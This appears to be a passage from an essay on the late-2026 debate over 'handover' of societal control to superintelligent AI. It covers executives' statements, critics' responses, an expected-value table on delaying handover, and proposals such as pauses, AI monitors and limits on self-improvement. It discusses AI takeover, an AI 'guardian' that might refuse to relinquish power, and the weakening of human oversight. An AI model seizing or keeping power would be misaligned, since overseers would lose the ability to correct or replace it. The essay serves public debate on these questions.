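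Rival executives took the other side. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in early November, "I want people to have the agency over the future". After Anthropic's breakthrough in mathematics, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills (2026) quoted both men in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report published on 25 November, and wrote that critics were targeting a common view inside Anthropic.

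According to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. A company spokesperson responded that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had often argued publicly for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

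Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* uses the phrase "terrible idea" for government by AI.

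Anthropic's CEO also distinguished handing over human will from automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports his complaint that competitors talk about human control while selling products that automate just as much. The complaint is reasonable, since all the leading companies sell agents that work for long periods without human input.

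Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) wrote that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Williams also cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one critic's impression, and nobody has published a proper survey.

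Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sides with Amodei on this narrow point in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He finds the statement consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. The closest to contrary evidence is a 2023 slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Mowshowitz doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He also considers the Axios framing uncharitable, because everybody who uses a coding agent already gives AI some power to decide.

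Amodei's recorded words support him on government by AI, but they also show that he is willing to let AI make life-and-death decisions. He could sincerely hold both positions. But a long series of separate decisions to automate could amount to handing control to AI without anyone choosing to do so. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as observing that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organisations have prospered for decades by embracing machines and tend to give more and more of themselves to them.

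### Whether distrust of rulers favours AI

Supporters of handing power to AI have a serious argument. Human rulers have starved and murdered millions of people, and a wise AI that cared about everybody would surely govern better than Stalin. Some compare this to switching to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive less.

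The comparison with self-driving cars leaves out most of what makes government difficult. People agree that a crash is bad, researchers can observe many journeys, and a city can withdraw the cars if they start to fail. But there is no agreed measure of good government, there may be only one handover of power to an AI to observe, and people might not be able to reverse it.

Amodei's reply to Axios also contains the best answer to the argument from bad rulers. He wrote that the case against autocracy applies unchanged to government by AI. People distrust dictators partly because nobody can question or replace them, and nobody could question or replace an AI in a dictator's place either.

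Even if an AI replaced human rulers, people would first have to train it, decide what counts as proof that it is aligned, and put it in charge. Those people would probably be a few executives and officials, who could give it values that suited them. Anyone who distrusts powerful people therefore has reason to distrust them during the handover too.

Alexander would hand over power only to an AI that people had found to be fully aligned. That condition matters a lot, because in October 2026 METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in models far weaker than that. Suppose that a year of good AI government is worth 100, a year of human government is worth 70, and a year under a badly aligned AI is worth 0. Suppose also that the future lasts 1,000 years and that nobody can undo a handover.

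| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 1,000 × 70 | 70,000 |
| Hand over now, 90% sure that the AI is aligned | 1,000 × 0.9 × 100 | 90,000 |
| Study it for ten years, then hand over if 99% sure | 10 × 70 + 990 × 0.99 × 100 | 98,710 |

Ten more years of imperfect human government is far less bad than a 10% chance of losing everything. So even someone who wants to hand control to AI should want to wait, provided that the ten years bring more certainty and no rival hands over control first.

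On these numbers, handing over eventually is also better than never doing it, so people who would never hand over need another reason. They might think nobody could ever be 99% sure. Or they might value governing themselves even when they do it badly, as many countries have preferred independence to a more efficient foreign ruler. In the table, they would give a year of human government more than 70 because people had chosen it.

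A temporary handover might avoid some of the danger. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's argument imagined an AI "guardian" with a fixed term of office, after which people could elect a different model or end the arrangement. When asked, Claude said that it would see itself as temporary and work to become unnecessary, but many generals have said the same after a coup. A fixed term works only if the AI gives up power when the term ends and people can still govern. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* thought that keeping human institutions in place was necessary for taking power back but probably not enough, because the institutions would weaken from lack of use.

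### What the different sides recommend

People who think a failure would be permanent mostly want nobody to build superintelligence. MIRI says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks every plan for building superintelligence without handover either collapses or leads to something worse, so he concludes that the remaining option is not to build it. Not building it would remove the danger of both takeovers, but every government able to build it would have to hold back and trust the others to do the same.

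Writers disagree about what to do if governments won't agree to a pause. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades, but wants a backup plan. The most safety-minded companies would keep their lead, then pause together for as long as it lasted and use their nearly superintelligent systems to study alignment. A two-month lead over their nearest careless rival would give them two months for this work. Alexander opposes the advice to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), under which worried companies and employees should quit the race whatever others do.

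Mowshowitz answers in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason not to stop. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the backup plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because in both a small group decides that it is good and therefore speeds up. This objection draws on the same history as the common reply. If people can't reliably control company founders, a plan that depends on a few founders pausing at the right moment is risky, although it may still be better than no plan when a pause fails.

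Others put more hope in oversight. According to Mowshowitz, Boaz Barak wants aligned AIs to monitor the rest and to stay far enough ahead that no misaligned system can endanger the world. Barak accepts that this would require a cap on the speed of progress and doesn't know a good way to set one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants companies to report to government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would take little effort and would also help people who favour a pause.

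Amodei suggests a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human direction. Anthropic says it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without substantial human oversight and understanding. But The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September. A useful limit would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, because the share of code they write is no longer a good indication of who is in charge.

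People who mainly fear human takeover want to spread power among several developers, branches of government and countries, as Davidson and colleagues recommend in their report on AI-enabled coups. Spreading power conflicts to some extent with pausing AI development, because every additional developer would have to agree to stop. Each additional developer also adds to the risk that someone builds a badly aligned system by mistake.

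Stronger institutions would help against a takeover by either AI or powerful people. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called it "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would bring. Courts and legislatures could hire people who understand AI, and governments could keep enough trained staff to run essential services without it. Shutting AI down would then be less disruptive, and a handover to it would stay reversible for longer. Institutions change slowly, however, so strengthening them would help most if somebody also slowed the technology down.

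A pause on AI development could create its own problem of control, because whoever enforces it needs the power to inspect data centres around the world and shut them down. A government that held this power alone could stop its rivals while secretly continuing its own AI development. A treaty could instead let rival countries inspect one another. Any of them could then report a violation, and no country could exempt itself from inspection.
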